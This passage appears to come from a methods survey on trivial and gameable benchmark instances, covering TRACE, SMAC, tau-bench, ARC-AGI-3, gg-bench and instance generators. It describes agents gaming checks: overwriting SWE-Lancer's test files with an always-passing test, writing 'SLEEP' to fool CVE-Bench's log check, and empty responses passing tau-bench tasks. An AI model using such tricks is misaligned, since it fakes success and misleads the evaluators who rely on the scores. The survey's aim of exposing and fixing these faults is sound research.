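Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, went furthest in checking levels against model accuracy. Their generator, TRACE, states how some events relate in time and asks about a pair whose relation it has not stated. With n events, the difficulty score is

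D = n^1.75 × w,

where w is the average weight of the stated relations. "Equals" has a weight of 0.8, "before" and "after" have 1, and "overlaps" and "during" have 2. The researchers chose the exponent so that the smallest possible problem scores about 10. That problem has three events and two stated relations, such as "A is after C" and "B is during C", followed by the question of whether A is after B. The generator aims to state half of all possible relations, which gives these averages:

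| Target difficulty | Events | Stated relations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 45 | 7 | 10 |
| 80 | 10 | 22 |
| 115 | 12 | 33 |
| 150 | 14 | 46 |
| 185 | 16 | 60 |

Zhou and colleagues tested eight models on 200 questions per level. An answer counted as correct only if the conclusion and every written step were valid. The average correlation between difficulty and accuracy was −0.96. GPT-5-mini's accuracy, for example, fell from 93.5% at the lowest level to 72.5% at the highest.

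This is good evidence that higher levels are harder on average under the test's conditions, but part of the effect comes from a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer. At the highest level, DeepSeek-R1 ran out of tokens on 74 of the 200 questions. It finished the other 126 and got 121 of them (96%) right in every step. Its low score of 60.5% at that level therefore mostly reflects the limit, and a higher limit might have removed most of the decline.

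The correlation also doesn't show how hard individual questions are. The difficulty score describes the whole network of events, while a question concerns only two of them. If half of the relations among 16 events are stated, and these are spread at random, two events with no stated relation to each other have an average of about 3.5 other events directly related to both, and about 98% of such pairs have at least one. If A is before B and B is before C, a single step shows that A is before C, regardless of the other 13 events. Some questions labelled 185 may therefore be as easy as those labelled 10, except that the solver must find the right event in a longer list.

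Zhou and colleagues do not report how often such a one-step rule works or how a constant answer would score. The main results of Malek and colleagues and of *ArgGYM* also include no trivial baselines. In TRACE's pool of possible questions, twelve have the answer "no" for every one with the answer "yes", so a constant "no" could score well on final answers alone, though it would fail the check on written steps. The one-step rule would pass that check whenever it applies. Running it on the 1,200 published questions would take seconds and show how many of them need a longer chain of reasoning.

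## Interactive tasks that can be passed without the tested skill

In an interactive test, a system takes a series of actions, each of which can affect what happens next. The system's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A trivial heuristic here is a very simple policy, such as doing nothing, acting at random, or repeating a fixed sequence of actions whatever happens. Each of these three policies has passed part of a well-known benchmark.

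### Winning battles without looking

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), released in 2019, consists of 14 small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each learning agent controls one unit and has a limited field of view. The agents have to cooperate against an army controlled by the game's built-in AI. In one battle, six units must block a narrow corridor so that 24 enemies can't surround them. SMAC became a popular way to compare methods for training cooperative agents, and by 2022 the best methods won most of the battles nearly every time.

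SMAC has no generator, so every attempt at a scenario starts with the same units in the same places. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) pointed out that if the starting state and the effects of every action are fixed, some fixed sequence of actions does as well as any policy. To test how close SMAC comes to this condition, they trained agents that received only the current time step and their own ID number.

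When trained with a method called MAPPO, these restricted agents did as well as normal ones in several scenarios. With eight marines against nine, or 27 against 30, they did much worse than normal agents but still won often. With a second method, QMIX, they could win some scenarios that they could not win with MAPPO. They failed with both methods in only four scenarios, including the corridor. Ellis and colleagues plot the win rates as curves and do not list exact values.

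The restricted agents still received SMAC's list of currently available actions, which includes attacking an enemy only when that enemy is in range. An agent that always prefers to attack enemy 3 will therefore react to the battle by starting to shoot when enemy 3 comes into range. A truly fixed sequence of actions might win less often.

These policies also needed a lot of training on the battles used to test them, so they are more like the program that stores an answer than a rule someone could name in advance. But normal agents also train and test on the same battles. SMAC gives full credit for a memorised solution, which is a serious flaw in a test of whether agents can respond to what they see.

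In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues took normally trained agents and tried to predict their estimates of future reward from the time step alone. The typical error was below 12% of the average estimate in all but one of the scenarios tested. This is weaker evidence, because the best action may depend on differences of a few percent between estimates, and a prediction with a 12% error would miss those.

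The new benchmark, SMACv2, generates each battle by drawing the unit types and starting positions at random. In some battles the enemy's positions mirror those of the agents' team, and in others the team starts in the centre with enemies along four diagonals. Restricted agents did not learn a good policy in any of the new scenarios, even where normal agents won often. Each result comes from only three training runs, but the pattern was the same throughout. Random generation removed a shortcut from SMAC, although it had produced many of the trivial instances in GAMUT.

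SMACv2 also has a harder variant in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it. Hiding enemies made little difference until Ellis and colleagues also removed the list of available actions. This suggests that the list had helped agents considerably, perhaps including the restricted agents in the first experiment.

### Credit for doing nothing

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents on customer service for an airline and an online shop. A language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy to follow and tools for changing a database of bookings or orders. After the conversation, a program compares the database with the correct final state.

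Some customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state matches the starting one. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that returns only empty responses passes all of them. On the airline tasks, it beat a GPT-4o agent, which scored 35%.

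Later models often scored below 38% too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks, and at least seven scored lower than an agent that did nothing would have. GPT-5 with medium reasoning scored 30%.

If 19 of the 50 tasks (38%) require no change, GPT-5, which passed 15 tasks overall, must have failed at least four of those 19, presumably by changing something it should have left alone. That is a real mistake, so these tasks do test something useful, but the total score mixes the ability to leave things alone with the ability to make the right change. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54%, or 27 tasks. If it passed all 19 no-change tasks, it completed only 8 of the other 31 (26%). If it failed all 19, it completed 27 of the other 31 (87%).

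It is unclear whether anyone has corrected the no-change tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) still used τ-bench and described the same rule, under which an agent succeeds if the database matches the expected outcome. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) used the successor, τ²-bench, which also has 50 airline tasks, though the tasks or their scoring may have changed.

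### Easy instances and weak checkers

A SMAC agent that replays a memorised sequence of actions does win the battle, so even a perfect checker would give it credit. The fault is therefore in the instances, and the remedy is to change them, as SMACv2 does.

SWE-Lancer tests whether agents can add features to software. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving any tasks by overwriting the benchmark's test files with a test that always passes. The tasks themselves may be as hard as intended, but the same trick would work on new ones, so the remedy is to deny the agent access to the test files.

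They made a similar repair to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security flaws in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes the database pause and learns about its contents from the delay. The checker searched the database's log for the pause command, SLEEP, so an agent could get credit by writing the word anywhere in a query, even if the command never ran. This fault inflated scores by 32.5%, and they fixed it without adding tasks.

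The do-nothing result involves both faults. If only the final database is checked, an agent that read the policy and refused scores the same as one that never replied. Checking the conversation too would not fully solve this, because an agent that politely refuses every request would still pass the no-change tasks. The designers could prevent this by pairing each forbidden request with a nearly identical permitted one and giving credit only if the agent handles both correctly. Zhang and colleagues used the same idea for logical formulas.

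Zhu and colleagues also mention the do-nothing result under both of their main headings, task validity and outcome validity. Task validity requires that only a system with the tested skill can solve the task, and outcome validity requires that a passing result means success. They found a related fault in WebArena, a test of using websites. Some of its questions have "N/A" as the correct answer, and the language model that marks replies accepted an empty one.

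### Games written by a language model

A generator can also produce whole games with new rules. In *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's o1 to write 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games, along with code to run each game and a description of the possible moves. The resulting benchmark, gg-bench, scores a language model by how often it beats a trained opponent.

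The opponents learn by playing against earlier versions of themselves for a million steps, and the researchers save a copy at four points in training. Before a move in a match, each opponent simulates 100 games from the current position and chooses the move that led to the most wins.

One filter discards games whose code crashes when two random players make legal moves. Another runs each game with GPT-4o-mini and discards any that takes more than 100 moves or an hour and a half, because faulty code often failed to notice that someone had won. The last filter tests whether skill matters. The four saved copies play each other, six matches per pair, and the game stays only if one copy beats another more than 80% of the time. Language models then play against the loser of the most one-sided pair, so there is evidence that a better player can beat their opponent. Only 126 of the 1,000 games passed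 every filter.

Six matches are too few for this test. If a coin toss decided the game, one copy or the other would win at least five of six matches with probability 14/64, or 22%. Four copies form six pairs, so the chance that at least one pair passes is 1 − 0.78⁶, or about 77%. Most games of pure luck would therefore pass the filter. The winners' average in such games would be about 87%, not far below the 91% that Verma and colleagues report.

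Most of the games are not pure luck, judging by the language models' scores. Llama-3.3-70B won 7.4% of its matches. It would win about half of the games decided by luck alone, so at most 15% of the games can be of that kind. GPT-4o won 8.9%, and o1 did best with 36%. The main results don't include a player that chooses legal moves at random. If such a player won 8% of its matches, the weaker models' scores would mean very little, but the gap between them and o1 would still be informative.

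The filters also don't test simple strategies. In one of the games, Prime Claim, players take turns claiming the numbers from 1 to 25. A prime adds its value to the claimant's total. A composite number does the same but also gives the rival the sum of its factors. Each number's net value is what it adds to the claimant's total minus what it gives the rival. These values are the same for both players and never change, so the best possible strategy is always to take the remaining number with the highest net value. A player needs some reasoning to work this out from the rulebook but doesn't need to plan ahead during the game.

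Verma and colleagues checked 10 of the 126 games by hand, and the code matched the rules in all ten. This is encouraging, but if a quarter of the games had errors, a random sample of ten would still contain no faulty games about 5% of the time.

Filtering also changed the mix of games. Number games rose from 20% to 37% of the total, while combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because the end of a fight is harder to program. When GPT-4o wrote the games instead of o1, only 10 of 1,000 passed the filtering, and eight of those were close copies of tic-tac-toe.

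### Screening out random play in ARC-AGI-3

People designed the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, but used programs to look for trivial levels. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal.

The foundation already knew from the original, non-interactive benchmark that brute force could be a problem. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that teams in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of that benchmark's private puzzles, mostly by searching through huge numbers of possible programs.

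Some of the six games in the 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 were "too friendly to random search", according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winning entry learned which actions changed the screen and otherwise explored more or less at random. It completed 18 levels but needed about 256,000 actions. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that a purely random agent solved six levels of the three private games within 4,000 actions per game, one level more than an agent built on a language model.

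The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes two checks of whether random play can win levels in the full benchmark. In the first, a random player takes up to a million steps in each game and must not complete any level after the first. In the second, a program maps a level as a graph, with a node for each state and an edge for each action, and uses the graph to calculate or bound the chance that random play wins, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. First levels serve as tutorials and may be easier, and random play wins one of them 1 time in 355.

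Random play is a poor test for some other trivial policies. Suppose a level requires pressing one of five keys 20 times in a row. A policy that always presses that key wins in 20 steps, but the chance that 20 random presses all hit it is 1 in 5²⁰, or about 1 in 95 trillion. Even a million random steps would almost certainly not win. The program could find the solution in the graph if it explores far enough, and testing the five policies that always press the same key would take almost no computation.

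*Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) claims that simple policies of this kind can win all 25 public games, ten of them with a single action. This is not credible as it stands, because each game should have at least six levels, which one action can't complete, and Liew's own random player won none of the games with 200 actions each. Liew also found that clicking without coordinates crashed 18 of the games, and that the software then reported a win. Many of the games therefore probably seem trivial only because the checker is faulty.

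The scoring gives little credit for lucky or exhaustive search. If a typical good human player needs h actions to complete a level and the system takes a actions, the level scores (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15. Official runs stop at five times the human number of actions, and a level completed at that limit scores 4%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15, so a system that completes only that level just before the limit scores less than 0.3% for the game.

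### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on

When the benchmark came out in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, the best result among leading models. Scores are now much higher, but they depend on how much of its earlier reasoning a model can keep between actions. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

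OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the effect of these two features on GPT-5.6 Sol in July. With them, the model completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, gives results for that newer model with both setups. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the score of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, with the adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra's standard score comes from ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

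| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Systems built specially for the benchmark also do well. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry ran an open model for nine hours on one graphics card without internet access. Its agents test guesses about the rules with a few actions at a time and save what they learn in files. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the competition uses different games and allows systems designed for the task.

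Random play and brute force within the games clearly don't explain the best results. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, whereas the random-search agents in the preview needed thousands of actions per level. The adapter reveals nothing about a game that the model hasn't already seen, so the gap between the two setups is mostly due to memory.

Preparation is harder to rule out. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, the same shortcut that worked in SMAC. It never reports official scores on those games, and instead tests leading models on 55 private games that are deliberately different from the public ones. A strategy written for particular games can also fail on others. With software designed around three of the public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but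 stayed at 0% on another game. Private games protect against replayed moves and narrow strategies, but less well against training on large numbers of similar games. The foundation believes such training has already inflated scores on its two earlier benchmarks.

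## Measuring and removing trivial instances

Trivial instances make solvers look more alike than they are, and they can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 instances are trivial. Method A solves all 60 and 4 of the other 40, for a total of 64. Method B solves 12 of the other 40, but it still ranks below A if it misses more than 8 of the trivial instances.

| Method | Trivial (60) | Others (40) | Score |
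|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 64% |
| B | 48 | 12 | 60% |

A solver that solves every trivial instance scores t + (1 − t)q, where t is the share of trivial instances and q is the share of the others that it solves. If solver A does this, and solver B solves only 80% of the trivial instances but leads A by 20 percentage points on the others, A ranks first whenever more than half the instances are trivial. More generally, if A leads by x on the trivial instances and B leads by y on the others, A ranks first when t is greater than y/(x + y).

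Someone who knows t could try to correct a published score by solving the formula for q, which gives (score − t)/(1 − t). This gives the correct 10% for A, but it gives 0% instead of 30% for B, because B did not solve every trivial instance. A reliable correction therefore needs results for each instance.

### Auditing a generator

An audit of a generator needs only a few steps:

1. Draw new instances at the default settings, and separately at each difficulty level.
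2. Choose several cheap baselines before looking at the instances. Depending on the task, these could be a constant answer, a random guess, a greedy rule, the check for pure equilibria or an agent that does nothing.
3. Report the score and computing time of each baseline next to those of the solvers.
4. Give every solver's results separately for the instances that each baseline solves and those it does not.

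The sample doesn't have to be large. In two-player random games with ten actions per player, the pure check succeeds 67% of the time, and a sample of 1,000 games would usually give an estimate within three percentage points of that.

A generator may produce trivial instances even if a baseline solves none of those sampled. If the true share of trivial instances is p, the chance of drawing none in a sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as an upper limit with 95% confidence and call it the rule of three. If the baseline solves none of 50 instances, the upper limit is about 6%, and if it solves none of 300, the limit is about 1%. The limit applies only to that baseline at those settings.

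Step 4 can mislead when the baseline is a guess. On yes-or-no questions, always answering "yes" solves every question whose answer is "yes", but the remaining questions are not hard, because always answering "no" solves all of them. Separating the two groups is still useful for finding a model that answers "yes" too often. To measure the skill itself, testers need matched pairs of questions with opposite answers.

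*DecisionPivot* (2026), a generated test of models that make decisions inside larger AI systems, audits its own generators. For each type of task, the audit takes the best score of three blind strategies: giving the most common answer, choosing the position where the right answer most often appears, and guessing at random. It then checks whether features such as item length give away the answer. The audit covers only specific shortcuts, and *DecisionPivot* also reports results for two rules that use part of the relevant information. In one task, always choosing the least risky-looking of three cases finds the one to approve 44% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. In another, which tests whether a model can tell if a call to a software tool is valid, checking only the call's format gives the right answer for 91.7% of items.

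When a format check scores 91.7%, a better model can beat it by at most 8.3 points. Scoring items in pairs, as *DecisionPivot* also does, would not help much, because a rule that is wrong on 8.3% of items would still get both items right in at least 83% of pairs.

Designers can only run the baselines they think of. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) proposes a way to find shortcuts those baselines miss in tests that combine text with images or video. The method splits the test questions into several parts, trains a model on all parts but one, and tests it on the part left out, using only the text throughout. After this training, the language model Qwen2-7B scored 17.9 points higher than before on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial understanding whose questions come from templates. The model must have learned patterns that run through the whole test rather than memorized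 answers, because it never trained on the questions used to score it.

A model that sees only the text of the questions can miss patterns that give away the answers if it hasn't been trained on the benchmark. Without the videos, larger language models did no better than smaller ones on VSI-Bench, so the text could appear to reveal little. The same procedure would work for generated puzzles, with a small model trained on simple features such as length, word counts and item order, then tested on whether it can predict the answers to new instances.

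### Filtering out what a rule or model can solve

Some generators reject unsuitable instances as they produce them. The generator in *ArgGYM* builds a candidate problem and checks that it contains the kind of reasoning the task is about. A symbolic engine then works out the state of the arguments, and the generator discards any candidate that fails either step. These checks ensure that the structure is present, but a solver may not need it to find the answer. A problem can contain several layers of attack and defence and still have the most common answer, which a solver could guess without working through them.

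Other designers use language models as the filter. In *LongReasonArena*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2025) test whether models can carry out long algorithms in text. They took programming exercises from the website LeetCode and had GPT-5 write an input generator for each. They accepted a generator if it produced ten valid inputs in a row and the reference solution ran more than 90% of its lines across those inputs. The second condition alone removes some trivial instances, such as those from a faulty generator whose inputs all made the solution stop at its first return statement.

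The difficulty level depends on how many lines the reference solution executes, from 100,000 to a million at Level 3. But a problem that takes the program many steps doesn't always require long reasoning. One exercise asks for all triples of numbers in a list that add up to zero. If there are none, a model can try a few combinations, stop, and correctly answer that none exist. Ding and colleagues therefore gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 five Level 3 inputs for each exercise and dropped the exercise if either model got all five right.

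This filter lets many guessable exercises through. If a guess is right on 80% of an exercise's inputs, a model that always guesses gets five out of five 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so testing with that model fails to remove the exercise about two-thirds of the time.

The published scores also suggest that shortcuts remain. Ding and colleagues estimate that a model needs at least ten tokens per executed line, or at least a million for a Level 3 input. Yet Qwen3-4B, which could write at most 32,000 tokens per answer, solved 8.3% of Level 3, where the best model, GPT-5, solved 27.8%. Qwen3-4B cannot have worked through those programs line by line. It may have found a faster method for some inputs and guessed on others. Scoring a few baselines that give the same answer to every input would help to separate the two.

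GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 also appear in the results. Removing exercises that a model solves tends to lower its score more than other models' scores. GPT-5 still came first, so the filter can't explain its lead. Claude Opus 4.5 was second at Level 1 but fourth at Level 3, behind OpenAI's o3 and o1, and the filter may have contributed to that. Ding and colleagues chose models from two families to reduce this bias. Publishing every model's scores on the dropped exercises would show how much bias remains.

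*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) tested how the choice of filter affects results for older language models. The researchers filtered several test sets with different models and ranked a range of models on the remaining items. Stronger filters lowered every model's score. On two tests of how one sentence relates to another, where guessing scores about 33%, nearly all models scored between 35% and 45%, so a few items could change the ranking. The filtered sets could also be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

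Designers can look for this bias by comparing a filter model with its close relatives. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, makes this comparison, though its designers worried that filtering would help the filter models rather than hurt them. Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, both filtered the data and took the final test, so the comparison provides little evidence about filtering in general.

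Pruning a test also changes its scores by chance, because the remaining questions are a slightly different mix. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* repeatedly removes the questions with the strongest text bias and compares the result with that of removing the same share at random. Any filtering method could use this control with almost no extra work.

### Searching for hard instances

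A filter can only select from the instances a generator produces, and if hard ones are very rare, there may be none to select. Fravel and colleagues instead search for hard instances directly by maximising the solver's running time.

One of the problems is a form of flow-shop scheduling. Ten jobs pass through five machines in the same order, but each machine may process the jobs in a different sequence. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible. The method needs an encoding that turns a list of numbers into an instance. For this problem, the list contains 50 durations between 1 and 100, one for each job on each machine. An optimiser proposes a list, the solver runs on the resulting instance, and the optimiser uses the running time to choose the next list. The optimiser needs no information about scheduling or how the solver works.

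The researchers recommend starting with instances that take 100 to 200 milliseconds to solve, so that the search can make tens of thousands of attempts. They suggest trying 20 optimisers with 15,000 attempts per run, then giving 100,000 attempts to each of the best two or three.

The last step is to measure the winning instances again. The searches ran on a shared cluster, where other programs can slow a solver down, so Fravel and colleagues repeated the final timings on a single machine. They also used new random seeds for the solvers that make random choices. One travelling salesman instance took 10 seconds with the seeds used in the search but only 1.3 seconds with new ones.

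The table compares the best instances with the hardest ones found by random sampling. For the two problems on 20 cities or nodes, the random-sampling figures also use new seeds.

| Problem | Hardest random instance | Found by search | Same instance, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability, 200 variables | 0.47 s | 12.0 s | not applicable |
| Travelling salesman, 20 cities | 0.79 s | 13.5 s | 8.0 s |
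| Hamiltonian cycle, 20 nodes | 0.28 s | 1.12 s | 0.48 s |
| Flow shop, 10 jobs and 5 machines | 4.5 s | 238.6 s | 235.3 s |

The most impressive result was for flow-shop. The hardest of 100,000 random instances took 4.5 seconds to solve and a typical one 0.13 seconds, while the search found one that took 238.6 seconds, with half as many attempts per run. Testing on random instances alone would have greatly understated how slow the solver can be. The gain was much smaller for Hamiltonian cycle, where the task is to find a round trip that visits every node of a graph once.

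An instance found this way may be hard only for the solvers used in the search. The satisfiability formula takes each of the three solvers in its search at least 12 seconds, but a fourth solver, march, needs only 0.63 seconds. When Fravel and colleagues added march and another solver to a four-member portfolio, the hardest formula they found took the fastest member 1.36 seconds. The same happened with small scheduling problems, one of which took Google's CP-SAT 18 seconds but IBM's CP Optimizer only a third of a second. The large flow-shop instance, however, was also hard for a solver not used in its search, CP-SAT, which could not prove a schedule optimal within ten minutes.

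An instance that is hard to solve exactly can be easy to solve approximately. In the travelling salesman test, the solver has to prove that no shorter tour exists. But when Fravel and colleagues ran a simple improvement rule on their 20-city instance from 300 random starting tours, 262 runs ended within 1% of the optimum. The instance would be close to trivial in a benchmark that accepts such tours. The unit vector games in the tests by Fearnley and colleagues had the same weakness, because they had no pure equilibrium but many nearly pure ones.

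The search also does nothing to keep the instances realistic. The large flow-shop instance has one job almost twice as long as the average and one machine with half the average load. The optimiser selected these features only because they slowed the solver down, though a real factory could have them. Search therefore estimates how badly a solver can perform, not how it will perform in practice. Fravel and colleagues propose reporting this estimate alongside standard benchmarks.

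The method takes a moderate amount of computing time. The experiments used about 184,000 processor hours in total, mostly to validate the method, and the researchers estimate that a new problem would take a few hundred to a few thousand. Larger instances could take far more, because every success makes the next attempt slower.

A ranking needs instances that separate solvers, and some instances are too hard to do that. Fravel and colleagues' five solvers all failed to solve one of the comparison formulas within the 60-second limit, so that formula doesn't help rank them. If 60 of 100 instances are trivial and no method solves another 30, only the other ten can affect the ranking. *MOSAIC* (2026) alternates between improving heuristics against instances and improving instances against heuristics, and it measures how well the instances distinguish between heuristics. In its smaller test, with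 instances of size 50, its instances were 25% harder and 36% more discriminating than those from an evolutionary search against two fixed solvers.

### Programs that write hard instances

Fravel and colleagues' search produces individual instances, and it is often unclear why they are hard. In *The Art of Being Difficult*, Nikoleit, Anand and colleagues (2026) search for short programs that generate instances. Their method starts from FunSearch, in which a language model tries to improve a given program. A scoring function runs the new program and measures how badly a chosen heuristic does on the resulting instance. High-scoring programs become starting points for later attempts. The researchers then simplify the best programs by hand and try to prove something about the result.

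In the bin-packing example, items arrive in random order, and the Best-Fit heuristic puts each one into the fullest bin with enough room. The score is the average number of bins Best-Fit uses, divided by the smallest possible number. The best program contained long runs of identical items, so the researchers reduced it to a list with two sizes. One version has bins of capacity 42, six items of size 7 and seven items of size 6. The best packing exactly fills one bin with the 7s and another with the 6s, so mixing sizes in any bin forces a third. Best-Fit puts items into the first bin until one doesn't fit, which avoids mixing in only 8 of the 1,716 possible arrangements, so it needs at least three bins more than 99% of the time. Larger versions of the list bring the score as close to 1.5 as desired, while the best example known before reached 1.3.

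The other three problems gave similar improvements. In hierarchical clustering, the ratio measures how much worse the clustering gets when each grouping has to be formed by merging smaller groups. The gasoline problem is to place fuel canisters around a circular route so that a vehicle can complete it with a small tank, and the ratio compares a rounding heuristic's result with the optimum. In the knapsack problem, an algorithm adds items one at a time and keeps a list of the best trade-offs between weight and profit. The ratio compares the length of the longest list along the way with that of the final list.

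| Problem | Best known before | Random local search | FunSearch alone | After human editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing | 1.3 | 1.478 | 1.497 | 1.5 |
| Hierarchical clustering | 1.0 | 1.36 | 1.538 | 1.618 |
| Gasoline | 2.0 | 2.11 | 3.05 | 4.65 |
| Knapsack | 2.0 | 1.93 | 647 | grows without limit |

Local search found a bin-packing instance nearly as good as FunSearch's, but it was a list of 13 unrelated numbers that nobody could generalise. A program with a clear pattern can produce instances of any size, so it is a new generator. In the knapsack case, the pattern led to a proof that the algorithm's running time can grow faster than any polynomial in the sizes of the input and the final list.

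The instances are still tied to one heuristic. A solver that sees all the items in advance and sorts them by size packs the bin-packing example perfectly, so a benchmark for such solvers should not include it as a hard case. The method also failed on some problems, and for k-means, a related clustering measure, it did not even reproduce the known bounds. Its results also depend on the starting program. In the bin-packing tests, starting from a simple loop gave better results than starting from a fixed list of numbers, and starting from the best known instance soon stopped producing improvements.

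### Games built from real data

Another remedy is to change the source of the instances, as SMACv2 did with random starting positions. *GUARD* replaces random payoffs with real data in security games, where a defender patrols and an attacker chooses a target. The wildlife games use 3,183 recorded positions of six elephants in a national park in Cameroon, so poachers gain most where elephants gather. The infrastructure games use hospitals, power lines, police stations and similar sites in New York City. Each site's value depends on its type and how many people live nearby.

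Part of the motivation is a proof that random Stackelberg games are nearly trivial. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds. Suppose each side has n actions and all payoffs are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each defender action, the attacker picks the response with the highest attacker payoff. The defender's payoff from that response is still a random number between 0 and 1, because it is independent of the attacker's payoffs. By committing to the action that gives the best result, the defender gets the highest of n random numbers, which averages n/(n + 1). With 300 actions, that is 0.997 out of a possible 1. Choosing the best single action from the payoff table is therefore almost as good as using the best possible mixed strategy.

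The experimental results are mostly consistent with this when one patrol can protect several targets. In the infrastructure game, the defender's best strategy mixed 14 options on real data but only 1 to 1.7 on average in three kinds of randomised game. In the wildlife game, it mixed 9 options on real data and 1.4 to 2 on average in the randomised games. Even randomising only the target values on the real map made the best strategies almost pure. These comparisons use one real game for each setting, so they do not show how often real data lead to complex strategies.

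In zero-sum games the result was the opposite. Equilibria in the real wildlife games had about 40% to 70% as many actions as those in the random games, and iterative algorithms converged faster on the real games. The pure check would find few trivial instances among large random zero-sum games, because they almost never have a pure equilibrium. Real data can therefore make a benchmark easier, and a researcher who wants difficult zero-sum games may be better off with random ones.

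Games built from real data can also be trivial. In some, patrols cannot reach certain targets from their bases in the time allowed, so the attacker has an obvious best choice. An audit would find such games by checking whether one attack is best against every patrol. Games built from real data also depend on judgments that do not come from the data, such as how much more a hospital matters than a school.

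### Testing whether generated instances are useful

Neural networks can also generate instances by learning from existing problems and producing similar ones. *Are Your Generated Instances Truly Useful?* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GenBench-MILP, a set of tests for such generators. The problems are mixed-integer linear programs, in which some variables must be whole numbers. A typical solver first drops that requirement, then branches into cases if any of those variables come out fractional. Each case is a node in its search.

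GenBench-MILP checks whether generated instances have valid solutions, resemble the originals in 11 structural features, and help with practical tasks such as tuning the solver. It also measures how hard the instances are and how the solver behaves on them. The table shows why resemblance is not enough. Each row covers 1,000 combinatorial auctions, and the two neural generators changed about 5% of each original.

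| Auctions | Similarity to originals | Average nodes | Median nodes | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | not applicable | 18.5 | 1 | 0 |
| DIG-MILP | 0.86 | 34.3 | 1 | 0 |
| ACM-MILP | 0.89 | 6,556 | 1,661.5 | 138 |

The generator with the higher similarity score produced problems that took about 350 times as many nodes to solve as the originals. Someone comparing only structure would have thought the two generators were equivalent.

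The original instances come from Ecole, a library with generators for several classes of problem, using settings that Luo and colleagues chose. In all three classes they compare, the median number of nodes is one, so the solver, Gurobi, finished at least half of the instances without branching. Those instances cannot be used to compare branching rules, which is a common research question in this field. They are not trivial in the strict sense, because Gurobi does a lot of sophisticated work before it branches, but a study of branching should still report how many of its instances require branching.

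If the originals are the standard, a perfect generator would reproduce their share of easy instances. DIG-MILP stays close to the originals, and so its instances also have a median of one node. Greater difficulty isn't always an improvement either, because harder instances may no longer resemble the originals. When a third generator, G2MILP, altered 10% of each independent-set problem, 982 of 1,000 runs hit the time limit, but the problems' similarity to the originals was only 0.47.

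Usefulness in practice is a better standard, though the evidence is noisy. Tuning Gurobi on DIG-MILP's auctions cut its running time by 61%, the same as tuning on the originals. For independent sets, tuning on ACM-MILP's problems made Gurobi 9% slower, 20% faster or 11% slower, depending on how much of each original the generator had changed. These results vary so much that a single tuning run is weak evidence of a generator's usefulness. Test results also depend on the solver. When Luo and colleagues split one set of problems into random halves, Gurobi's results were almost identical on both, while those of another solver, HiGHS, differed widely on one of the three measures.

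### Keeping the easy instances

Deleting every trivial instance can also hide differences between weak systems. Suppose two systems solve 50% and 20% of the trivial instances and none of the others. If 60% of the instances are trivial (t = 0.6), the systems score 30% and 12% on the full benchmark, but both score zero on the instances that remain after deletion. This matters for small models, for early stages of training and for new methods that are not yet competitive.

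Easy instances also help find mistakes in the test itself. If a strong solver fails on an instance that a one-line rule solves, the cause may be a fault in the checker, the prompt or the answer format. DeepSeek-R1's oddly low score on the shallowest negation questions from Malek and colleagues was a sign of a possible fault of this kind.

Labelling the trivial instances is therefore usually better than deleting them. Benchmark designers can keep them as a separate group, leave them out of the main score, and publish the baseline that solves them so that others can label newly generated instances the same way. The labels need updating when someone finds another shortcut, but old results remain usable if researchers published a result for each instance.
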